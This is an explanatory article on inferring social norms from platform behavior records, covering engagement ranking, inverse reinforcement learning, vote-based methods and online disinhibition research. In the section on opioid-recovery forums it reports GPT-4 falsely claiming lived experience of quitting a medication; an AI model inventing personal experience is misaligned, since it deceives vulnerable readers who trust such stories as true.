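# Inferring human norms from online behavior that platforms have distorted

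## What is being inferred, and from what kind of record

A norm is a shared standard of what a group's members should or should not do. Social scientists have long studied norms by asking people and by watching them. Engineers and researchers now also use online platforms' records of what billions of people click, write, share and watch as evidence of what people value. These records are hard to interpret because both the users and the platform shape them. A few users write most of the posts, some users behave online in ways they would not face to face, and ranking software favors whatever is likely to hold attention. Inferring a norm from such a record means accounting for these influences to identify the standards that people actually hold.

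A case from Facebook shows how the inference can go wrong. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official about a successful BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying." It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, but many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe the case in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, drawing on internal company documents. Earlier that year Facebook had begun to order its News Feed by how much "meaningful" interaction a post was likely to provoke. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment thirty. Before some multipliers that depended on who was interacting with whom, a furious paragraph under the post added thirty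 times as many points as a like.

The point system did not record what a comment meant. Angry comments raised a post's score, a higher score brought more readers, and anyone judging by the scores would have concluded that Facebook's users wanted more posts like this one. Yet many users told Facebook's data scientists in a survey that summer that their feeds had got worse. Peretti was not neutral, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but a team of Facebook's own data scientists took up the complaint and warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

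### Four things the record might be evidence of

"People want heated replies" could mean several things. Suppose a user, Maria, sees a stranger's sneering post about her home town and writes an insulting reply. In the moment, she may want to hit back, or she may only want to defend the town and use an insult as the quickest way to do it. The next morning, she wishes the feed had never shown her the post. If a friend asked how people should treat strangers online, she would say that nobody, herself included, should insult them. The platform has recorded her reply, but not what she wanted in the moment, what she preferred the next morning, or how she thinks people should behave.

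*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of wanting that are easy to confuse. One shows in the choices people make among the options they happen to notice, and the other in the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Many users complain about how morally heated online talk is but still engage with posts that outrage them. Lazar and colleagues suggest that these users may underestimate how much the habit harms them over time, lack a real alternative, or give in to an impulse.

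What Maria wants on reflection still differs from what she thinks others should do. After careful thought, she might want to watch public quarrels but think people shouldn't start them. She might also never want to see a vulgar joke but think others are free to tell one. So even a perfect model of the feed she would choose for herself would not be enough to infer how she thinks other people should behave. Lazar and colleagues add that a person may endorse a public sphere that supports democratic deliberation but never come across a button that would let them express this.

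Only two of the four targets correspond to norms. Psychologists distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most members of a group do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most members approve or disapprove of. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) made this distinction in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* and explained that people confuse the two because what a group approves of is often also what its members typically do. In ordinary life, one is therefore a fair guide to the other.

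The best-known experiment by Cialdini and colleagues shows that what people do can be a poor guide to what they approve of. The researchers put handbills under the windshield wipers of cars in a hospital parking garage and watched whether 139 returning visitors dropped them on the floor. They had cleaned the garage for some two-hour blocks and strewn it with wrappers, cups and cigarette butts for others. In the clean garage 11% of visitors littered, compared with 41% in the dirty one. When visitors first saw a member of the research team, posing as a stranger, drop a handbill, they noticed the state of the floor more, and the figures became 6% and 54%. Most people who saw this in the dirty garage therefore littered, although the researchers had chosen to study littering precisely because disapproval of it was so widespread. An observer who had only the records from that condition, and who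 assumed that people approve of what they do, would have got the injunctive norm (what people approve or disapprove of) backwards. The experimenters had changed the visitors' behavior by changing their surroundings, without changing their convictions. A social media feed is similar in that someone other than the user decides how much disapproved behavior it shows.

The finer details of the littering work have held up less well than the main effect. At an amusement park, the same team found less littering on a path with one stray handbill (10%) than on a spotless path (18%), but the difference was not statistically significant. FORRT's *Social Norms* reports that a 2021 replication again found that the state of the surroundings mattered, but also that even a single piece of litter can lead people to break the rule.

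### Working back from choices to values

The formal version of the problem comes from artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which specifies how much each action or outcome is worth, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function of an agent, called the demonstrator, from its behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for demonstrators who act optimally and names two uses for it: learning a skill from an expert, and finding out what a natural system is optimizing. Norm inference is closer to the second use.

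People do not act optimally, so the method needs a behavior model, an assumed rule linking what a demonstrator values to what the demonstrator does. The standard one is the Boltzmann or "noisily rational" model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to bring many kinds of human feedback under one formula. In its simplest form it reads:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(a))}{\sum_{a' \in C} \exp(\beta R(a'))}$$

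Here $C$ is the choice set, meaning all the options open to the demonstrator, and $a$ is one of them. $P(a)$ is the probability that the demonstrator picks $a$, and $R(a)$ is the reward of $a$, meaning how much the demonstrator values it. The function $\exp$ raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. The sum in the denominator runs over every option $a'$ in the choice set. It only makes the probabilities add up to one, so authors often omit it and write $P(a) \propto \exp(\beta R(a))$, where $\propto$ means "proportional to". The number $\beta$, which is zero or greater, measures how reliably the demonstrator picks what they value. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always pick the option they value most.

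Inference uses the formula in reverse, to estimate values from choices. Suppose Maria can write a heated reply or a calm one, and an analyst thinks it equally likely that she values heat over calm by one unit or calm over heat by one unit. With $\beta = 1$, she would write a heated reply 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. After one heated reply the analyst should be 73% confident that she values heat, and after three in a row 95%. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), built this kind of updating into IRL, which then gives a probability for each candidate reward function instead of a single answer. The result depends heavily on the assumed $\beta$. If the analyst had set it at 3, one heated reply would have produced the same 95% confidence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating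 $\beta$ is particularly harmful to the inference. In this example, it would lead the analyst to treat a slip as strong evidence of what Maria values.

A wrong choice set can distort the inference just as much. Suppose a user does not care whether a post is heated or calm, and the feed shows eight heated posts and two calm ones. The user replies to one at random, so over many feeds 80% of the replies go to heated posts. An analyst who ignores the feed and treats each reply as a free choice between "heated" and "calm" will compute $\beta(R(\text{heated}) - R(\text{calm})) = \ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ and wrongly infer that the user strongly prefers heated posts. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that when nobody observes the options directly, the analyst may get them wrong and infer a worse reward function.

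For decisions that unfold over time, researchers replace $R(a)$ with a quantity that includes later rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes a version that uses $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Replying online is such a decision because a reply brings answers and may change what the feed shows next.

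Whichever version one uses, the mathematics doesn't specify which of Maria's four answers $R$ represents. The Boltzmann model allows for random slips, but a temptation someone gives in to every evening is not random, so the model includes it in $R$ as though it were a value. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey 2018), Owain Evans, who has studied this problem, gives the example of someone who promises to clean the house, then gets a last-minute invitation to a party and cannot resist. Their behavior alone doesn't show whether they acted on a bias or because they value living for the moment. Identifiability theory covers whether unlimited data of the same kind would settle the question.

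Economists had the same idea earlier and called it revealed preference. In Paul Samuelson's 1938 version, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. The affordable baskets are the choice set. IRL contains this as a special case, because as $\beta$ grows without limit, the Boltzmann model reduces to the statement that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other option in the set. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) apply the term to platforms. They write that ranking algorithms typically optimize for users' revealed preferences, meaning engagement such as clicks, shares and likes. Their audit of Twitter found that this kind of ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse about their political opponents.

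### From a conviction to a data point

Suppose Maria believes that nobody should insult strangers. Several things have to happen before any trace of that belief reaches a database, and each can distort the record.

Most people who hold a view never post it. Birchtree's *It's just a slice* quotes the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who says that just 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. A count of posts therefore does not measure even the descriptive norm, which concerns what most members of a group do. People who do post may write differently from how they would speak, because some people feel less restrained on a screen, an effect called online disinhibition. Engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the activity they are predicted to provoke, then governs both what people can respond to and who sees their responses. Order alone matters when people stop scrolling early.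 Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, notes that Instagram's users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

The rewards people get from others for their posts also shape what they write next. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the 2018 ranking change had led its social media team to move from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". By their own account, the parties' staff wrote what the ranking rewarded, so their posts are poor evidence of what they thought proper.

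Last, the platform logs some reactions and drops others. It logs praise and disgust alike as comments, and if Maria sees an insult, disapproves and scrolls on, it logs at most a short pause. The platform also decides how much each logged action counts. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook gave its emoji reactions five times the value of a like, although Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that people can use them to show dislike. Facebook's weights did not rest on long study. CNN Business quotes an internal note from December 2017 about how to use "rigorous research and science" to decide what a like or a comment should count for "in a little over one month", though a company spokeswoman said that a significant amount of research lay behind the system. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, found that in the code Twitter released that year, taken at face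 value, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets and a retweet for as much as two likes.

These distortions compound. In a group of 100 users, suppose 90 believe that nobody should insult strangers, and never do it themselves. The other ten see no harm in insults, write 97% of the posts, and put an insult in half of theirs. Insults then appear in 48.5% of all posts. If the ranking shows posts with insults twice as often as posts without them, insults appear in about 65% of what people see. A norm that 90% of users hold then looks like a minority view, even though nobody has changed their mind. Apart from the 97%, these numbers are invented, and real heavy posters may not be the people who approve of insults.

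### Who relies on the record, and why they do not simply ask

Recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what users see, rely most directly on behavior as evidence of what people want. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) says that most widely used feeds optimize some mix of likes, shares, comments, views and time spent, as measures of user approval. The code that X, formerly Twitter, published in January 2026 fits this description. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the company had replaced its hand-written ranking features with a model that predicts engagement from each user's history. Narayanan describes the attitude behind such designs as "the algorithm knows best". An engineer who hears that people would like fewer party photos during working hours may answer that, if they really wanted that, the system would already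 have learned it from their behavior.

Developers of language models train them on web text, including forum threads and comment sections, so the models learn which replies tend to follow which posts. Some developers also treat votes on forum answers as a sign of which answer people prefer.

Asking people directly would avoid some of these problems, and platforms do run surveys, but one obstacle is that surveys produce much less data. YouTube researchers explained in 2016, in a passage that Narayanan quotes, that they trained on completed watches rather than thumbs or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more of them. By Narayanan's estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves more than half a million interaction records, far more than the number of survey questions anyone would answer. Where platforms offer controls for adjusting a feed, Lazar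 and colleagues note, only a small minority of users touch them, so the people who state their preferences this way are again unlike other users.

Answers also depend on when people are asked and what they are asked. Davey observes that most people value getting up early to exercise if asked before bed, but value the warm sheets when morning comes. Asking whether someone enjoyed a post is a question about their own experience, so it would miss the disapproval of a reader who loved an insult but thinks nobody should have written it. In early 2021 Facebook asked users something closer to a norm, whether posts were good or bad for the world, and trained a model on the answers to demote the bad ones. Narayanan recounts that the first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version.

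## What current methods recover from social media records

Researchers outside the platforms mostly work with public posts, replies, vote totals and timestamps. Some apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to each account's sequence of actions. Others treat votes and replies as a community's judgment of what its members write. So far the IRL studies have mainly recovered habits of using a site, such as starting threads instead of answering people. Researchers who use votes and replies come closer to recovering norms, but they struggle to separate what a community approves of from what it finds typical or funny.

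### Rewards inferred from sequences of actions

Most of the IRL work uses maximum-entropy IRL, which extends the Boltzmann model from single choices to whole sequences. The analyst lists the situations an account can be in (states) and the things it can do in them (actions). A program then searches for the rewards that make the recorded sequence most probable, assuming the user's behavior is otherwise as random as possible. The program can assign rewards only to the listed states and actions, so an analyst who leaves something out cannot discover that people value it.

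In *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020) tried to distinguish Russian trolls, who posed as ordinary Twitter users to manipulate discussion of the 2016 US election, from real users. In their model, an account is in one of three states, depending on whether other people have just retweeted it, replied to or mentioned it, or done nothing. The account can then take one of four actions: tweet, retweet, reply or stay silent. The researchers estimated a reward for each combination of state and action, 12 per account, for 342 trolls and 1,981 other users.

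A classifier that saw only the 12 rewards reached an AUC of 89.1%, meaning that if it were given one random troll and one random other user, it would rate the troll as more troll-like about 89% of the time. An older method, which grouped accounts by their own actions and ignored how others responded, had failed to separate the trolls from other users. Trolls made up between 14% and 17% of the accounts in four of its five groups, and 5% in the fifth. On average, trolls had a higher reward than other users for posting original tweets, whatever feedback they had just received, which fits people whose job is to spread a message.

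The model doesn't represent what the tweets said. An insult and a condolence both count as "tweet", so none of its 12 rewards could express a norm against insults. One of those rewards was for staying silent when nobody else had reacted, but the data contained no such moments, because Twitter's record shows an account only when it acts or when someone engages with it. Maria's silent disapproval of an insult would therefore be missing from the data.

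Yuan, Schneider and Rizoiu (2025), in *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a richer model for Reddit, a site made up of topic forums called subreddits. They used data on 5.9 million interactions involving 662 users. The model's 12 states record whether a user is new to a thread or has already taken part, what kind of contribution the user last made, and whether a reply has just arrived. The six actions are starting a thread, commenting on the original post, waiting for a reply, and replying in agreement, in disagreement or neutrally. A language classifier sorted the replies by stance.

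The researchers computed a policy from each user's reward function, meaning the probability of each action in each state, and grouped users with similar policies rather than comparing their rewards directly. One of the five resulting groups contained 124 "Disagreers", who often posted disagreeing replies, especially to people who had disagreed with them, and seldom waited for an answer. Yuan and colleagues write that the purpose of these users "seems to be to disagree with others", but the data support only the weaker claim that they disagree often. They may enjoy it, or want to correct errors, or mostly come across posts they object to. The researchers cannot use the model to distinguish these explanations, because none of its states describes which posts Reddit had shown the user. The group's size also doesn't show how common such people are on Reddit, because the researchers deliberately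 included the most active users of each forum in the pool they sampled from.

Disagreement is also a poor measure of hostility. Only five of the 45 users from r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that Reddit later banned, were Disagreers. Yuan and colleagues read 100 comments from the forum and found that much of the content was abusive or hateful, but users agreed with each other and aimed the abuse at third parties. An analyst who used disagreement to detect a norm of civility would have judged the forum fairly polite.

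In *Beyond Content*, the same group (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) later tested how much the reward estimates add, using 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Russian operation. They gave classifiers several descriptions of each user and scored the results by macro-F1, which weights performance on trolls and on ordinary users equally. Policies derived by IRL scored 93.4%, a plain count of how often each user took each action in each state scored 93.9%, and a method that imitates behavior scored 94.9%. When the classifiers saw only a user's first three actions, the plain count scored 91.4% and IRL scored 88.9%.

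The classifier could identify trolls from their habits alone, such as their tendency to start threads and their reluctance to reply to anyone. Its success is therefore no evidence that the inferred rewards match what anyone values. Many different reward functions can also produce the same behavior, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and a classifier can work well with any of them.

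### Testing whether any reward function fits

The troll and Reddit studies assume that each user is pursuing some reward. Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, tested a version of this assumption on about 140,000 YouTube videos from 2007 to 2015. They treated everyone who engaged with videos in one category, such as gaming or news, as a single agent. The state is whether a video had more than 10,000 views a day after publication. The action combines two measures taken a day later, the number of comments (above or below 100) and the balance of likes over dislikes (negative, neutral or positive). This gives six possible actions, each a tally of many people's behavior.

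"Rationally inattentive" means that finding out the state takes effort, so the agent also chooses how closely to look. The test asks whether any utility function $u$ (the economist's term for a reward function) could make the group's behavior optimal. One requirement is that

$$\sum_{x} p(x \mid a)\,[u(x,a) - u(x,b)] \ge 0$$

for every action $a$ that the group took and every alternative $b$. Here $x$ is the view level, and $p(x \mid a)$ is the share of videos at that level among those where the group took action $a$. In words, no other action would have served the group better on average. A further requirement is that groups could not gain overall by exchanging their ways of paying attention.

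Commenting passed the test in 10 of the 18 categories. Without the attention requirement, all 18 passed, so the easier test could not have distinguished purposeful behavior from other behavior. Even passing the stricter test shows only that some utility function fits the behavior.

Hoiles and colleagues also used the fitted functions to predict behavior, and report 83% accuracy. For each of two view levels in nine categories, they compared the action with the highest inferred utility to the action most strongly associated with that view level in other videos. The prediction was right about whether there would be many or few comments in 15 of the 18 cases (83%), but it matched the exact action in only five. Predicting many comments for videos with many views, and few for the rest, would have been right in 16.

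The researchers found that the number of comments $c$ grows with the number of views $v$ roughly as $c = 0.023 \times v^{0.88}$, and they concluded that users prefer to comment on popular videos. By this formula, a video with 10,000 views has about 76 comments and a video with a million views has about 4,400. Comments per thousand views fall from 7.6 to 4.4, so a typical viewer is less likely to comment on the more popular video. This suggests that the popular video collects more comments because more people see it. The higher total doesn't show that any individual user prefers to comment on popular videos.

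### Votes as a sign of approval

A vote is better evidence of a norm than a comment count, because the voter is responding to something another person did. In *ValueScope*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) used a Reddit comment's upvotes minus its downvotes as a measure of the community's preference in 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance. They followed the return potential model, an older idea from social science, which describes a norm as a curve showing how much a group approves of each degree of a behavior, such as from very rude to very polite.

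Raw scores would not give this curve, because a polite comment may also be posted earlier, better informed or on a more popular topic. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite each comment at different levels of one dimension, such as sarcasm or formality, while keeping its content. A second model, trained on real scores, predicted each version's score under the same post. If the formal version of a comment has a higher predicted score than the casual one, the difference estimates how much that community rewards formality. They found, for example, that r/askscience favors very supportive comments much more than its parody, r/shittyaskscience, does.

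The rewriting deals with differences in content, but it cannot show why people vote as they do. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) extracted values from highly upvoted comments in 80 subreddits. In its 2022 data, only humor and being relatable appeared in at least three quarters of the communities. Redditors enjoy jokes, but few would say it's wrong for a commenter not to joke. A comment can therefore score highly because people like something about it, even if they don't think others should do the same.

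A study of health forums shows that comment scores miss some norms. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) set out to list the norms for giving support in five subreddits on recovery from opioid use. They took the ten posts from each forum whose comments differed most in score. For each post, they paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring comments that offered relevant support and dated from about the same time. Two coders with experience in substance use research compared each pair and wrote down why the community might have preferred one comment, and a third expert reviewed their lists. The researchers then added norms from the forums' written rules and from 61 published articles.

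The comparison of scores identified many sensible norms, including offering hope, sharing one's own experience and not overwhelming people in distress with information. It also identified the written rule against prescribing doses or treatments, but missed the rule against asking for or sharing identifying details, which the researchers found only in the written rules and the literature. Probably few comments that break this rule remain to be voted down, because moderators delete them or members rarely write them. Scores may therefore contain less evidence of a norm when a community enforces it well.

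Mittal and colleagues also found that a norm can depend on who follows it. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, answer posts from these forums and checked its replies against their list. About 30% of the replies met the norm of sharing lived experience. In one, the model claimed to have quit a medication itself. Readers of these forums value such stories because they expect them to be true, so a model that learned from high scores to tell them would be learning to deceive readers.

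### Turning typical replies into training data

A method from March 2026 does without even the votes, at least in principle. In density-guided response optimization (DGRO), which Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose for communities that have no labeled examples of good and bad replies, the researcher assumes that replies which resemble many others the community has accepted are the ones it prefers. It works as follows:

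1. Collect replies that the community has accepted, in the sense that they stayed up and drew engagement, and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
2. For a new thread, find the most similar past threads and take the replies to them. The paper uses 150 threads.
3. Measure how densely these past replies cluster around each candidate reply to the new thread.
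4. Label the candidate in the denser region "preferred" and the other "dispreferred".
5. Train a language model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard technique that makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

The density in the third step comes from

$$\hat{p}(x \mid h) \propto \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

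where $h$ is the new thread, $x$ is the embedding of the candidate, $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the embeddings of the past replies, and $\lVert x - x_j \rVert$ is the distance between two embeddings. The number $\sigma$ controls how quickly a past reply stops counting as distance grows. With $\sigma = 1$, a past reply at distance 1 adds 0.61 to the sum, and one at distance 3 adds only 0.01. A candidate therefore scores well if the community has often said something similar in similar threads.

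To check that density tracks preference, Gerard and Volkova used the Stanford Human Preferences data, which consist of pairs of replies to the same Reddit post. Reddit users' votes determine which reply counts as preferred. The share of pairs in which each method picked the reply with more votes was as follows, where guessing would give 0.50:

| Subreddit | Density over all topics | Density in similar threads (DGRO) | Supervised model |
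|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| r/askbaking | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| r/askculinary | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| r/askhistorians | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| r/changemyview | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

DGRO's measure scored between 0.57 and 0.72, and the supervised model, trained on labeled votes, scored between 0.65 and 0.80. This is a meaningful result for a method that used no labels, and in r/askhistorians DGRO nearly matched the supervised model. It also did better where the votes were more lopsided, which Gerard and Volkova take as a sign that density reflects the community's judgment. However, a lopsided vote can also mean that many more people saw one of the replies.

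The test cannot show that votes express norms, because it uses votes as the standard. A method that predicted every vote correctly would score 1.00 even if people had voted only for what made them laugh. For this test, the researchers estimated density from a pool that held both winning and losing replies, so a high density meant only that a reply was typical, not that people accepted it. Typical behavior is the descriptive norm, and votes are at best a rough sign of the injunctive one. The table therefore shows that the two agree in these forums more often than chance but far from always.

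Gerard and Volkova then trained models for communities without labeled pairs: eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialized forums, and Russian-language groups documenting conflict on the social network VKontakte. They counted replies and reposts, as well as upvotes and likes, as signs of acceptance. Replies are a doubtful sign, as the angry comments under BuzzFeed's post showed. Three language models judged DGRO's output against that of a model fine-tuned directly on the community's text. According to the paper's table, they preferred DGRO in 53.8% to 57.6% of comparisons. The lowest figure is for eating disorder groups on Reddit, for which the paper's text gives 58.8% instead. Given the table's margin of error of 3.1 points, 53.8% is barely above the 50% expected by chance, while 58.8% is clearly above it.

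The judges assessed relevance and authenticity, where authenticity meant matching the community's usual tone and framing. In a sample of 200, the language models' judgments matched those of the majority of human experts 78% of the time. But a reply can match the usual tone and framing of an eating disorder forum and still be one that its members, on reflection, would not want a vulnerable person to read.

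Gerard and Volkova write that acceptance should not count as endorsement or consent, that people who only read or have left a community contribute nothing to the signal, and that organized voting could corrupt it. In a toxic community, DGRO would learn the toxicity. It can also fail when neither candidate response resembles anything the community has said. In a thread about the safety of a weight-loss drug, it ranked an irrelevant sentence about the keto diet above a confused question about pharmacies, and training would have treated that ranking as a preference. They consider DGRO unsuitable for aligning models across a whole platform and call for human supervision where communities are small, polarized, fast-changing or harmful. They say that without governance and the community's consent, it should be used only for analysis.

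### Inverse reinforcement learning without a feed

The inference becomes much easier when researchers control the setting, as an experiment from December 2025 shows. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues tested whether a program could learn how altruistic a cultural group is by watching its members play a game. They recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which players cook onion soup against the clock. Each player had onions close by, while a chef in the next kitchen, who was secretly a program, had to walk much farther to get them. Players could pass onions to this chef, but doing so took time away from their own soups. In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

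The researchers then applied maximum-entropy IRL to 2,958 recorded trips with an onion, 476 of which ended with the player giving it away. They described each moment of the game by features such as the player's position and who was holding an onion. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, the estimated reward for an onion in the other chef's hands was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. These numbers are much easier to interpret than a reward for tweeting after a retweet, because the feature describes a benefit to someone else and the rules of the game determine what the player gives up to provide it.

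The learned rewards also carried over to new situations. In six kitchens with different layouts, the program trained on Latino players still put more weight on sharing. It also gave more in a game about donating money, after the researchers matched "onion" to "money" by hand. No people played the donation game, so this result shows that a reward function can transfer to a new task, but not whether it predicts what people would do there.

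The game avoided several problems that affect the Twitter and Reddit studies. The researchers knew every option a player had. They also recorded each time a player kept an onion, whereas Twitter's record omits most times someone sees a post and does nothing. And they could use data from before anyone had influenced the players. In the second round, players changed sides, and the program helped a random half of them and ignored the rest. Those who received help shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. Because this experience clearly affected how players behaved, Oliveira and colleagues used only the first round for training. Social media records rarely include such a period, because the platform has been choosing what people see all along.

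The two reward values may still reflect more than culture. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers report that gender also influenced behavior. The stakes were also low, since players received the same payment however many soups they delivered. The researchers did not ask players what they believed, so the method recovered only how much each group shared on average. It could not distinguish a player who kept every onion and felt guilty from one who saw nothing wrong with keeping them.

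## Whether people change online or a few hostile people are seen more

Unlike the players in the onion-soup game, people in a comment section don't all count equally or play by the same rules. If an analyst finds insults in a fifth of a forum's comments, either ordinary people may be writing things they would never say to someone's face, or a few people may be hostile everywhere and the internet lets far more people see their hostility.

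The two explanations call for different corrections. Suppose a forum has 100 users and 20% of its comments contain an insult. It could be that all the users write equally often and put an insult in 20% of their comments, though they almost never insult anyone in person. Or ten users could write half of the comments and put an insult in 40% of theirs, while the other 90 never insult anyone. If a hostile few are responsible, counting each user equally lowers the average to 4%. If everyone has changed, it stays at 20%, and the analyst instead needs to correct the behavior model, which wrongly assumes that people act on their values online just as they do elsewhere. Making that change for the ten hostile users would also be a mistake, because it would attribute their insults to a loss of restraint online when they had no such restraint to begin with.

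### The case that ordinary people change

The standard account of how people change comes from the psychologist John Suler. Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, traced the loss of restraint to six features of online life:

- Dissociative anonymity: people can keep what they do online separate from the rest of their lives, and so avoid owning it.
- Invisibility: nobody sees a frown or hears a sigh, even when the people talking know each other's names.
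- Asynchronicity: a reply may take minutes or months, so people can post something hostile and leave before anyone reacts.
- Solipsistic introjection: readers give the other person an imagined voice and character, until the exchange feels like a conversation in their own head.
- Dissociative imagination: some people treat online life as a game whose rules have nothing to do with everyday life.
- Minimization of status and authority: signs of rank such as dress and surroundings disappear, so people speak to a superior more as they would to a peer.

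Suler used "toxic disinhibition" for the rude language, threats and hatred that can result when people feel less restrained online, and "benign disinhibition" for unusual openness, kindness and generosity. The benign form can also mislead an analyst. If the members of a support forum are warmer there than anywhere else, their posts will make them seem warmer than they usually are. The two forms can be hard to separate, since someone may confide in a stranger too quickly and regret it later. Suler proposed this as a theory and reported no experiment.

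In *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) found that eye contact was the only one of the three factors that had a significant effect on its own on flaming, meaning hostile language such as swearing, threats and name-calling. Anonymity, which people usually blame and which the researchers expected to matter most, made a difference only in combination with eye contact. In the experiment, 142 students at two Israeli institutions communicated online under one of eight conditions, which varied whether they were anonymous, visible and in eye contact.

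With about 18 students in each condition, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of anonymity. They also compared only online conditions, so they could not measure how much people's behavior online differs from their behavior in person. Some older experiments that Lapidot-Lefler and Barak review did compare the two. In one from 1984, people who argued over moral dilemmas by computer flamed more than people who argued face to face. In another, flaming was rare in every condition but more common in text than in person or by webcam.

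Evidence from China also suggests that anonymity is not essential. Chinese social platforms require users to register with their real identity. Ding, Lin and Chen (2025) surveyed 1,574 students at seven secondary schools in Fujian province for *Why individuals with trait anger and revenge motivation are more likely*. Students prone to anger reported more cyberbullying, but only if they also scored high on toxic disinhibition, so the link exists under a real-name system. It is unknown whether the system weakens the link, because the researchers had no comparison group of anonymous users and hardly any students admitted to bullying anyone. Registration also identifies users to the platform, but not necessarily to the people they insult.

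The questionnaire's scale for toxic disinhibition may also have partly measured a norm. One of its statements was "Writing insulting things online is not bullying." A student may agree with this because they think online insults are acceptable, without having lost any restraint.

The best-known evidence that ordinary people turn hostile comes from Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*. They recruited 667 people online and gave some an easy quiz and others a very hard one, which put the second group in a worse mood. Participants then had to comment on an article about the 2016 Democratic primary. For some, the first three comments under the article were troll posts. Two experts judged whether each participant's comment was trolling, without knowing which condition it came from.

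When participants took an easy quiz and then saw civil opening comments, 35% of their posts were trolling. Either a hard quiz or hostile opening comments raised this to just under half, and both together raised it to 68%. The 35% is high partly because the definition of trolling was broad and covered irrelevant remarks as well as abuse. For example, it included a post that only predicted that Ted Cruz would become president.

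Participants did not seem to approve of the troll posts that influenced them. Only 36% of the votes on the hostile opening comments were upvotes, compared with 90% for the civil ones. Those who voted against trolling were not necessarily the ones who then trolled, but the pattern resembles the littering experiment. In both, seeing others do something made people more likely to do it, even though most people disapproved.

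Cheng and colleagues then studied 16.5 million comments on CNN.com, using readers' flags as a sign of trolling. Users who had not been flagged in any earlier discussion wrote 26% of the flagged posts. When the writer of the fifth post in a thread was new to that thread, the post had a 2% chance of being flagged if none of the first four had been, and a 49% chance if all four had. Information about the preceding posts also predicted which posts would be flagged better (an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing) than the user's identity or past record did (0.66).

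These figures are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The other 74% of flagged posts came from users who already had a flag, and a first flag can also belong to a habitual troll. For most of their analyses, the researchers also removed banned users, many of whom were obvious trolls, to study the general population. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, point out that a study with this filter cannot show how much people differ in their average hostility. Cheng and colleagues also did not observe anyone offline, and a bad day and rude company may make people just as unpleasant in person.

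Even where people do behave worse online, an analyst needs to know why, because the same insult could have different causes. Voggeser, Singh and Göritz (2018), in *Self-control in Online Discussions*, distinguish three: some people do not intend to be civil, some intend to be civil but cannot stop themselves, and some could stop themselves but do not notice that the situation calls for it. In terms of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), people who do not intend to be civil are acting on their reward function, those who cannot stop themselves are failing to act on it, and those who miss the cues have misread the situation.

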